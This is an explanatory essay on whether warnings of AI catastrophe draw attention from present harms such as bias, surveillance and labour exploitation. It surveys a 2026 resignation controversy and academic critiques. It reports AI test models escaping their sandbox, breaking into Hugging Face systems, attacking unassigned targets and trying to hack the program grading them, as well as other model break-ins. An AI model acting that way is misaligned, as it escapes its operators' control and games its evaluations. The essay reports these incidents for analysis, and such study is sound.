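# Does alarm about AI catastrophe divert attention from AI's wider social risks?

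## How the dispute arose and what its terms mean

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which dangers of artificial intelligence deserve attention first. Some people warn that future AI systems could kill much or all of humanity. Critics reply that such warnings draw attention away from harm that AI does now, such as fraud and surveillance. They add that the warnings treat AI as if it acted independently of the companies that build it and the societies that use it. The argument is at least ten years old, and it reached a mass audience in September 2026.

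On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. He had worked for about three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he wrote that the two were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human being.) His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the safety work at both companies too weak for the pressure around it, not fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought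 that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. This was a personal estimate, and he did not explain how he reached it. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, posted that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) has the text of all three posts.

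The heads of the companies followed on Saturday 12 September. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for AI developers to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the call the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories all came out for a slower pace within nine hours. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed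 the obstacles to slowing down: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and a White House that did not want to lose its lead over China.

The objections came just as fast. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded two days after Coxon's post with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He wrote that AI was already doing harm and that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". On 14 September the science writer Philip Ball called the warnings a distraction, and on 16 September Jacobin published Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). On 1 October the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had just won a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the harms of AI, said in a Democracy Now! interview, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding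 Oversight* (2026), that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

### Ten years of the same argument

In a second, longer article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball remarks that people had voiced such warnings for years, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a panic.

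In October 2016, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published a comment in *Nature* titled "There is a blind spot in AI research". They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use, and that there was no agreed method for assessing how those systems affected people. They proposed "social-systems analysis", which means tracing a system from its design to its effects on different groups, using law, sociology, anthropology and other fields that AI laboratories seldom consulted.

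Two public statements in 2023 took the dispute beyond academic journals. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. New Lines Magazine quoted the letter's best-remembered lines, including "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In the same paragraph, the signatories also asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs, so the letter covered more than loss of control. Amodei did not support a pause at the time, and in his 2026 essay he still thinks one would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares trying to learn from them to studying human psychology by experimenting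 on bacteria.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who did most to make modern AI possible.

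Critics responded quickly to both documents. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warned that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and other researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. An article in The Conversation argued that OpenAI had something to gain from public fear, because rivals could copy what it had built, free alternatives would soon flood the market, and it had no other protection against competitors. Three years later, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya made a similar accusation about Amodei's essay. Within hours of its publication, he called it a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

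### What the words mean

People on both sides use the same few terms loosely, and some of the quarrel comes from that.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or loss of control over AI, whether or not humanity recovers. Every existential risk is therefore also catastrophic, but humanity could recover from many catastrophes. In his essay, Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a catastrophe but not human extinction.

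The published odds of "doom" mix extinction with other bad outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several of them together. Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent is a chance of human extinction, while Amodei's 25 per cent, from 2025, is a chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover much besides extinction. The time frames also differ. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", while Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years to 2036. When Marcus tells readers not to worry about 2030, he is answering Coxon but does not address most of the period Hubinger's estimate covers.

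*Present harms* are harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and lost work. "Present" refers only to when they happen, not to their size, and a present harm may well grow much larger.

*Social context* means the institutions, power relations, history and local conditions that decide whom a technology harms and how. It is the hardest of these terms to define in the abstract, but an incident from July 2026 makes it fairly concrete. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on some of its models, which were supposed to have no internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei's account is mostly about the agents, which he describes as a devoted collective that attacked targets nobody had assigned and tried to hack the program grading it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic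 AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, which focuses mostly on the company. In her account, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, its engineers had mistakenly left a route to the internet open, and the operators could have shut the system down at any time if they had been watching.

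The two accounts are compatible, as Anthropic's statements about break-ins by its own models show. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that in July the company blamed three such incidents more on its operations than on alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it gave more weight to the models' part, saying that botched test setups had made the break-ins possible and the models' own reckless reasoning had led them to go ahead. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Anyone who looks mainly at the agents will want more alignment research and more time to do it, while attention to the company leads towards security rules, inspection and liability.

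*AI safety* and *AI ethics* name two research communities. People in AI safety mostly study severe risks from advanced systems; they test, for instance, whether a model deceives its overseers or could help someone build a weapon. People in AI ethics work on fairness, accountability and present harms; they ask, for instance, whether a hiring program marks down women and who is responsible if it does. The communities overlap, and many researchers would accept either label or neither. Their subjects also overlap. Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the risks of AI, in the same sentence as loss of control and bioterrorism.

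*Context sceptics* are critics who say that alarm about catastrophe neglects social context, whether or not they think catastrophe is possible. Marcus dismisses the scenario of extinction by 2030. Ball argues in the longer article that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. The Noema essay is further still from Marcus's view and suggests that work on present concerns would also help prevent existential risks in the longer term.

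### Three claims that usually travel together

Ball's September column makes three different accusations. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy scholar at University College London, who says that talk of existential threats may obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it to. He adds that the talk might be a kind of salesmanship, since a technology able to end civilisation must be powerful. And he objects that the usual stories blame the software and leave out the firm behind it.

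Critics who call alarm about catastrophe a smokescreen are making the *diversion claim*, that it reduces the attention, money or legislation given to present harms. Those who call it salesmanship are making a form of the *interest claim*, that it serves the companies that build AI. The complaint about responsibility is a form of the *omission claim*, that analyses of catastrophe leave out social context and are worse for it, even if no attention is diverted.

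An invented case shows how each of these three claims can be true without the others. Suppose a company warns that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and a parliamentary committee takes up the warning. The company's analysis covers laboratories, DNA suppliers and hospitals thoroughly, and the resulting law costs the company a lot of money. But the committee spends its whole session on viruses, and a bill against discrimination in automated hiring fails for lack of time. In this case, only the diversion claim is true. Only the omission claim is true if the hiring bill passes on schedule and the company still loses money, but its analysis consists of the model's scores on a biology quiz and ignores who could obtain the equipment. Only the interest claim is true if the analysis is thorough and the hiring bill passes, but the new law requires tests so expensive that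 smaller rivals leave the market.

Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, because each could be true without the others. The diversion claim is causal, so testing it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the alarm. Experimenters can show warnings of catastrophe to some people and not to others, then ask both groups how much they care about present harms. Funding records, press coverage and the fate of bills can also help, though they are harder to interpret. For example, a large number of headlines about extinction would not be enough to show diversion, because coverage of other harms may have grown as well. Timing can also mislead. Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered mainstream conversation, so a later rise in those worries would not necessarily be due to Coxon,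 and a fall would also need explaining.

The main evidence for the omission claim is what analyses of catastrophe include about institutions, power and local conditions. Every analysis leaves something out, so the critic must also show that the missing part would have changed the estimate of the risk or the choice of remedy, as it does in the Hugging Face case.

The interest claim needs evidence about gains, such as company valuations, the cost of proposed rules to large and small firms, and what the companies lobby for in private. It is easy to confuse with a claim about sincerity. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That is decent evidence about his motives, but not about whether his warning raised the company's value anyway, weeks before a stock market launch that could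 price Anthropic at $2 trillion. A reader of a later essay by Calo in the magazine *Undark* made a similar point about the executives: "Maybe they want you to believe it because they believe it." They may, and Ball thinks many of them do, but a sincere warning can still be profitable. The details of what companies ask for are stronger evidence. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national law that would require tests of the most advanced models and allow the government to block unsafe ones. Such a law could stop Anthropic's own products, or it could mostly burden competitors with less money for testing, depending on where it set its thresholds and who paid for the tests.

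## The case that alarm leaves society out and draws attention away from it

*AI and the falling sky*, by five ethicists in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), gives the fullest version of the context sceptics' case. It compares alarm about AI to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare concludes that the earth is ending, and the other animals join it in a stampede towards the sea until a lion stops them. Jecker and her co-authors' argument is milder than this comparison, because they ask readers to take existential risk from AI seriously alongside other urgent concerns and object to looking at it in isolation.

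### Who sounds the alarm

Much of the alarm comes from people who run, fund or work for AI companies. Jecker and colleagues see this as a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to bias a person's judgement about a primary one, such as public safety. The secondary interest can also be a friendship, a political commitment or a professional loyalty. People often fail to notice its effect on them, so those raising the alarm may be sincere.

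The argument does not establish the direction of the bias. An AI executive has a motive to exaggerate how powerful the company's products are, and another to play down the damage they could do. Which motive is stronger depends partly on whether companies profit from alarm. Jecker's remedy is fairly mild. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about the article, she says that technology workers can explain the choices open to developers but should not lead public debates about ethics. In the same release she praises a research partnership that Amazon and Nvidia help fund, so she does not seem to think industry money disqualifies a project.

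Writing in 2026, Ball argues that journalists and politicians defer to the wrong people. He quotes Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Interviewers assumed that the people who build AI must know best what it will do to the world. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", Ball writes, the presenter could only express astonishment. Senator Bernie Sanders told the same programme that one would have to be a "moron" to ignore the experts. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, an example any newspaper reader could have given. Ball adds that expertise in AI does not carry over to other subjects. He says that cognitive scientists despair of Hinton's claims about consciousness, and that drug developers are just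 as unimpressed by the forecast from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

This is a good reason not to defer to engineers on how governments, markets or hospitals would respond to a powerful AI system. It is a weaker reason not to defer to them on the narrower question of whether developers can control the models they are building. The people who have tried have a stake in the answer, but they have also seen things that outsiders have not.

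### Who is missing from the debate

Jecker and colleagues' second complaint is that many people are missing from the discussion. They cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of guidelines on AI ethics, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles and no African or South American country appeared. They also cite *Time* magazine's description of the typical effective altruist as a university-educated white man in his twenties from North America or Europe. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible using the best available evidence, and many of its members work on existential risk. People tend to overlook dangers they do not face. Jecker remarks in the University of Washington release that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a sexist or ableist algorithm will keep them from getting a job or a loan.

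Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) replied to the 2023 pause letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title refers to their 2021 critique of large language models. They wanted a say for some of the people who do have to worry about AI: immigrants who face automated checks at borders, gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering what AI systems produce. They did not want to leave the decisions to academics either, because many academics depend on Silicon Valley for money.

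The 2019 review is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covered AI ethics statements, not warnings of extinction. It suggests that rich countries dominate discussion of AI generally, including the side the critics prefer. There is better evidence that a wider group would reach different conclusions. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe two projects presented at Stanford in November 2023, neither of them about catastrophe. Researchers at Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos, and used what they heard to write rules for a language model. These differed in important ways from rules written by developers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model, and the results also differed from the company's principles.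 When the researchers trained one model on each set, the two performed equally well, and the model with the public's principles showed slightly less bias. So it matters who writes the rules, although the effect on behaviour was small in this case.

Third, Jecker and colleagues argue that developers need to know local conditions in order to foresee harm. They draw on Alexa Hagerty and Igor Rubinov, who found that AI is likely to have very different social effects in different places. The risk of discrimination is especially high when a poorer country uses an algorithm built in a richer one. Data are also scarcer in some places than in others. An average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, whereas the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people lacked internet access, generated none. A developer who relies on available data will know almost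 nothing about the Mozambican household, and may not notice the gap.

### The weight given to people who do not exist yet

Jecker and colleagues trace much of the alarm to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The philosopher Toby Ord defends it by arguing that favouring the present means favouring a tiny minority of all the people who will ever live. William MacAskill, another leading longtermist, concedes that the view can direct resources away from the world's poor. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan drew the conclusion sarcastically, asking why anyone should buy malaria nets when there is a robot apocalypse to stop.

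*A Sleight of Hand* (Tumilty, 2024), a commentary on the article, describes the calculation as a trick in which abstract, uncertain benefits to an unlimited number of people outweigh concrete harm to people alive now. In an invented example, if ten trillion people could live in the future and a research project lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion, the project would save an expected 10,000 lives, more than a health programme that is certain to save 9,000 people this year. But nobody can measure a change of one in a billion, and a guess of one in ten billion would reduce the expected figure to 1,000, making the health programme the better choice. Tumilty adds that the result often serves the status, power and profits of the people doing the calculation.

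Jecker and colleagues also reject the moral theory behind the sum. They say longtermists claim to speak for all humanity but reason like Western utilitarians, who add up everybody's well-being impartially. Many other traditions start from relationships. The southern African ethic of ubuntu permits some partiality towards people living now, and some African philosophers see past, present and future generations as one community. On this view, solidarity among the living could be a better way to care for the unborn than adding up well-being. They add that if AI wiped out humanity, the people who would never exist as a result would not be wronged.

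This part of the case is now out of date. In 2024 Jecker and colleagues could quote Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković as saying that AI was not an imminent global catastrophic risk. Hubinger's estimate runs only to 2036, and most of the people who would die in his scenario are alive today, so someone who rejects longtermism entirely can still object to those deaths. Jecker and colleagues acknowledge that longtermism does not logically require alarm about AI. Many people can also be alarmed about AI without being longtermists.

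### Other dangers, and the benefits

The next step is to put AI beside other threats to humanity. Nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant microbes could all become existential risks, and Jecker and colleagues find it inconsistent to halt AI on those grounds while doing little about the rest. They set out the whole field in a table, which comes to this in shortened form:

| Examples | AI? | Existential risk? | What to do |
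|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that could wipe out humanity | Yes | Yes | Take it seriously, without assuming that longtermism is the best response; consider fairness |
| Nuclear weapons, drug-resistant microbes, pandemics, climate change | No | Yes | Take them seriously; consider how they affect one another; foster international solidarity |
| Biased algorithms, false output, displaced creative work, misinformation, threats to privacy | Yes | No | Take the effects on vulnerable groups seriously; develop robust governance |
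| Very large benefits, such as faster progress in drugs and green technology | Yes | No | Weigh them together with the existential risks |

The charge of inconsistency depends on the other threats being at least as likely as AI to become existential. Jecker and colleagues call this plausible but give no estimates. Even if they are right, a government could also become consistent by doing more about nuclear weapons. The 2023 statement on extinction named pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI, so those who raise the alarm have not entirely forgotten other dangers.

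The links between the rows are more useful than the comparison between them. AI could speed up green technology, or it could raise emissions because large models use so much energy. Misinformation about climate science weakens support for cutting emissions, and conspiracy theories can help a disease spread. So a harm in the third row can worsen a danger in the second, and Jecker and colleagues would prioritize policies that lower several risks at once.

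Jecker and colleagues give examples for the third row. In a preliminary study, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. An American court fined a lawyer $5,000 for filing a brief full of precedents that ChatGPT had made up. They also cite a 2023 poll in which *Nature* asked 1,600 scientists about AI in research: 58 per cent said that it could entrench bias in results and 55 per cent that it could make fraud easier. They read this as a sign that scientists worry about the near term. But the poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is a poor guide to respondents' views on extinction.

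They differ from many other critics on the point in the fourth row. They credit AI with helping researchers find two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, and warn that halting development might lead to deaths by delaying similar discoveries.

### How alarm could push other harms aside

So far the argument has been mostly about what the alarm neglects. Diversion needs a mechanism, and the critics propose several.

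The simplest argument that alarm draws attention away is about contrast: a biased algorithm looks trivial beside the end of humanity, so people stop worrying about it. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short summary of their case, that catastrophe "sells too well". This psychological claim could be wrong. People who hear that AI might kill them could equally become more suspicious of the program that screens their job applications.

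A 2023 *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" described two other ways alarm could do harm. It argued that talk of all-powerful machines feeds a race between nations, since a government that believes in such a machine will want to have it before its rivals do. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of company executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules. Price and Connelly (2023) criticise the editorial in *Nature and the Machines* and quote its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The race could happen even if the public cared as much as ever about present harms, because governments would still try to keep up with each other.

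Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender argue that corporate AI research helps draw regulators' attention away from existing harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they write that AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and wage theft by the software that manages workers. Corporate laboratories, they argue, publish impressive claims that outsiders cannot check. OpenAI, for example, said that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data but would not reveal the data. People who fear catastrophe then cite such claims, they argue, and regulators turn to imaginary dangers. Bender was still making the argument in May 2026, when, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering,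 Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that companies were in effect telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

The complaint about secrecy is sound, and it applies to anyone who relies on company reports, including optimists. But Hanna and Bender also wrote in Scientific American that language models cannot reason, and that premise no longer holds. They compared the models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives random answers to questions, and the comparison does not fit the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. Hanna and Bender's list of harms still stands, because a wrongful arrest does as much damage whether or not the software behind it can reason. But they need a new argument for dismissing machines that "go rogue" as fantasy.

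Gebru and colleagues went too far when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which they listed as exploited labour and data theft, synthetic media, and concentrated power. The letter did mention propaganda, and they welcomed its proposal to watermark synthetic media. Their argument about responsibility was stronger. The letter referred to "powerful digital minds" and to a society that must adapt to them. They replied that the race to build larger systems is a series of decisions companies make for profit, and that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for their products' output.

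Ball found the same habit in reports on the Hugging Face break-in. The outside agency that OpenAI commissioned to study the break-in wrote about agents that ran "workstreams" and acted as "coordinators" and "recruiters". Brigitte Nerlich, a linguist at Nottingham University, pointed out that nobody described the companies in similar terms, as principal investigators with norms and ethics to observe.

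### Is it a moral panic?

In November 2026 Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental effects of AI, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix put the diversion claim in historical context. Their paper, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, uses the sociologist Stanley Cohen's 1972 account of moral panics. In Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a fairly small incident, and politicians and other authorities then condemn the culprits as a threat to society's values. Experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and the state responds with punishments, surveillance or new laws, which often outlast the panic. The culprits are usually a marginal group, and the fuss over them hides the deeper problems that had made people anxious.

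New technologies have set off panics before, and some have drawn attention away from wider social questions. Luccioni and LaCroix cite Amy Hasinoff's work on "sexting", which describes how fear about teenagers' sexuality overshadowed questions of privacy, consent and criminalisation. Barry Sandywell found that early panic about the internet obscured harder questions about globalisation and social hierarchy.

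Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the panic about AI reverses Cohen's model. The loudest warnings come from the heads, chief scientists and investors of the companies that make the technology, and the culprit is an imagined machine instead of a group of people. Those companies also ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China. Meanwhile, arguments about land, water, electricity, wages and data ownership become technical problems of controlling a future system. Luccioni and LaCroix call this *symptomatic reductionism*, which means treating the most visible symptom of a problem with social causes as the whole problem.

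They also blame the word "AI", which covers so many technologies that people easily apply claims about one to another. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend films and match photographs of faces, and denies that they form a coherent set. People can use this confusion to excuse real damage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer that AI would increase the use of fossil fuels over the next few years but that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful against climate change are mostly small predictive ones, while large language models account for the rush to build data centres.

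The history shows that a society can fear the wrong aspect of a technology, but not that this is happening now. Alarm is a moral panic only if it is out of proportion to the harm, and whether that is true of alarm about AI depends on how likely catastrophe is. Luccioni and LaCroix also supply some evidence against diversion. They report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted the construction of data centres, and that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Voters were evidently still concerned about water and electricity, though they might have been angrier without the talk of extinction.

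### What a purely technical analysis misses

The claim that alarm leaves society out is easiest to test in engineering, where investigators can establish what went wrong. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei and five colleagues, 2016) drew on 170 papers to sort accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matched three of those problems to real cases.

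One problem was safe exploration, or how a system can learn by trying things without doing damage. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber on a test drive in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software had not recognised her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review what operators did in the cars, but they rarely did so. American accident investigators named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. A safeguard also went unused in a 2016 Tesla crash in Florida. The autopilot was what safety researchers call an interruptible system, meaning that the driver could override it at any time, but he had come to rely on it and did not react.

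Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking its work properly is too expensive or too difficult. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson, a program meant to advise oncologists. Privacy law barred access to patients' records, so the developers trained it on guidelines and journal articles instead. In 2018 regulators approved a strikingly effective drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but Watson's developers had built it in such a way that four cases were too few to change its advice. The project closed without any doctor trusting Watson with patients.

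The remaining problem was negative side effects, which Amodei and his co-authors had treated as unintended results of what a system does. Raji and Dobbe object that some harm happens before a system does anything, such as the harm to badly paid workers who label disturbing images for it. They also argue that some harm is not accidental, because the builder gains from it and the people it hurts have no power to object.

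Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that safety researchers should study mistakes in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory, check their list of problems against real failures, and ask what affected people need as well as what designers intended. They picked a handful of cases to illustrate a point, so the cases can't show how often organisations rather than algorithms are at fault, but they do show that a working safety feature is not enough if nobody uses it.

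Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, generalise the argument. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) They come from the study of industrial disasters, where safety is a property of a whole system and an accident can happen while every part works as specified. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem for its 737 MAX-8 airliner was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner differed in important ways that Boeing did not tell the pilots about, and a series of fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues class alignment tests, filters and attacks by friendly hackers as work on components, which is useful but does not prove that a system is safe. They go further than Jecker and reject questions about the risk "from AI" altogether, because they think risk arises only when people, machines and institutions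 interact. That is a broad conclusion to draw from past disasters. In most of them somebody already knew about the danger and failed to act, whereas a new kind of machine might bring dangers that nobody has yet recognised.

In *Science* in 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, asked "AI safety on whose terms?" Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* says they aimed to place the risks of AI as a technical system within the larger sociotechnical systems it belongs to. A sociotechnical account attributes what a system does jointly to the technology and the people and institutions around it. They object that the prevailing technical agenda cannot answer questions about how to hold companies accountable or how to govern a technology that may transform society, according to the summary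 in Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024). They want more safety research, on a wider range of subjects. Valenzuela and Harding report that Lazar told the Stanford workshop the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

Participants at the same workshop heard an argument for inclusion from within technical AI safety. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT had studied what happens when somebody cares about several things but gives a machine a goal that covers only some of them. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the machine will eventually make that person's situation arbitrarily bad, because it takes from whatever the goal leaves out to get more of what the goal includes. Suppose a hospital's managers want both short queues and good follow-up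 care, but give their scheduling program only the goal of short queues. If both need the same nurses, the program will keep moving nurses out of follow-up care as long as each move shortens the queues a little.

Hadfield-Menell then read the proof another way, supposing that each thing left out of the goal is what some group of people cares about. On this reading, those people end up worse off than before the machine was introduced. Audience members pointed out that the proof treats these things as independent of one another. If good follow-up care keeps patients from returning to the emergency department, a program designed to keep queues short would do better by protecting that care. Whether an excluded group suffers therefore depends on how its interests connect with everyone else's, and finding out requires studying the actual hospital.

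### One triage program in two hospitals

Jecker and colleagues cite a formula from hazard analysis that makes it possible to put numbers on social context:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

They give an example of how to lower each factor. A culture of safety reduces the hazard, building in safety early in development reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability.

Suppose two hospitals install the same triage program, which decides how urgently each patient needs a doctor. The numbers in this example are invented. The hazard is the chance that the program rates a seriously ill patient as a minor case, which is 2 per cent at both hospitals. Exposure is the number of seriously ill patients each year whose treatment depends on the program alone. Vulnerability is the chance that a patient wrongly rated as a minor case suffers lasting harm.

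The first hospital is in a rich city and has plenty of nurses, who reassess nearly everybody in the waiting room, so only 1,000 seriously ill patients a year depend on the program alone. Most of those it sends home live nearby and come back if they feel worse, so vulnerability is 5 per cent. The second hospital treats as many people but is in a poor rural district and has few nurses, so 8,000 seriously ill patients a year depend on the program alone. Many live hours away and cannot afford a second journey, so vulnerability is 25 per cent.

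- City hospital: 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 1 patient harmed a year
- Rural hospital: 0.02 × 8,000 × 0.25 = 40 patients harmed a year

The program is forty times as dangerous in the rural hospital, yet its developer would report the same error rate for both hospitals. Context changes exposure and vulnerability but not the hazard. It also changes which remedy is best. If the developer halves the error rate, the program's errors still harm 20 patients a year in the rural hospital. If the hospital instead telephones everyone the next day, and this lowers vulnerability to 10 per cent, the number falls to 16. Enough nurses to lower exposure to 1,000 would, on their own, cut it to 5.

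Keeping the hazard fixed favors the developer. Kroll and colleagues describe a real program that American health services used to select patients for extra care. It used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that this measure would introduce it. If a similar problem doubled the error rate at the rural hospital, the program there would harm 80 patients a year.

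The formula also shows that this reasoning has less to offer somebody who expects a superintelligent system to defeat every defence. That person would count everyone on earth as exposed and put vulnerability at 100 per cent, so local conditions would change neither factor and only the hazard would be left. But the hazard depends on more than algorithms. Competition, law and management influence whether a company builds such a system, how carefully it tests the system and whether anybody is watching when it runs. Jecker and colleagues themselves propose a culture of safety as the way to reduce a hazard. In lesser catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or a long failure of the power grid, exposure and vulnerability would still vary enormously from place to place.

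### Which parts depend on attention moving

Several parts of the sceptics' case are predictions that could prove false. If contrast works as Jecker and colleagues suppose, reading about extinction should make people care less about biased algorithms. If Hanna and Bender are right about regulators, officials who take extinction seriously should spend less effort on discrimination and wage theft than they otherwise would. If *Nature* is right about a race, governments should spend more on AI, or relax their rules, because they have heard how powerful it may become.

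Other parts of the case would hold even if all of those predictions failed. Uber's managers neglected their supervision regardless of how much the press wrote about extinction, and the rural hospital's patients would be no safer if the whole country were talking about triage software. Gebru and colleagues demand that gig workers and immigrants have a say, which is a claim about who is entitled to decide, so no survey of public concern could refute it. The conflict of interest would also be a reason to seek independent advice even if alarm doubled the budget for work on present harms.

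The charge of moral panic and the comparison with nuclear weapons belong with neither group. Both depend on how probable an AI catastrophe is. If the danger were large and close, a critic could be right about every omission and about the shift in attention, but still be wrong to complain about that shift.

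## The case that alarm takes nothing from other concerns

The simplest defence of alarm is that public attention can grow. Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who has taught AI ethics but says his heart is mostly in AI safety, explains this in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. News about AI safety may persuade people that the consequences of AI matter, and then AI ethics can gain attention and money too. Ethics would have to lose whatever safety gains if the attention and money for all work on AI's consequences were fixed.

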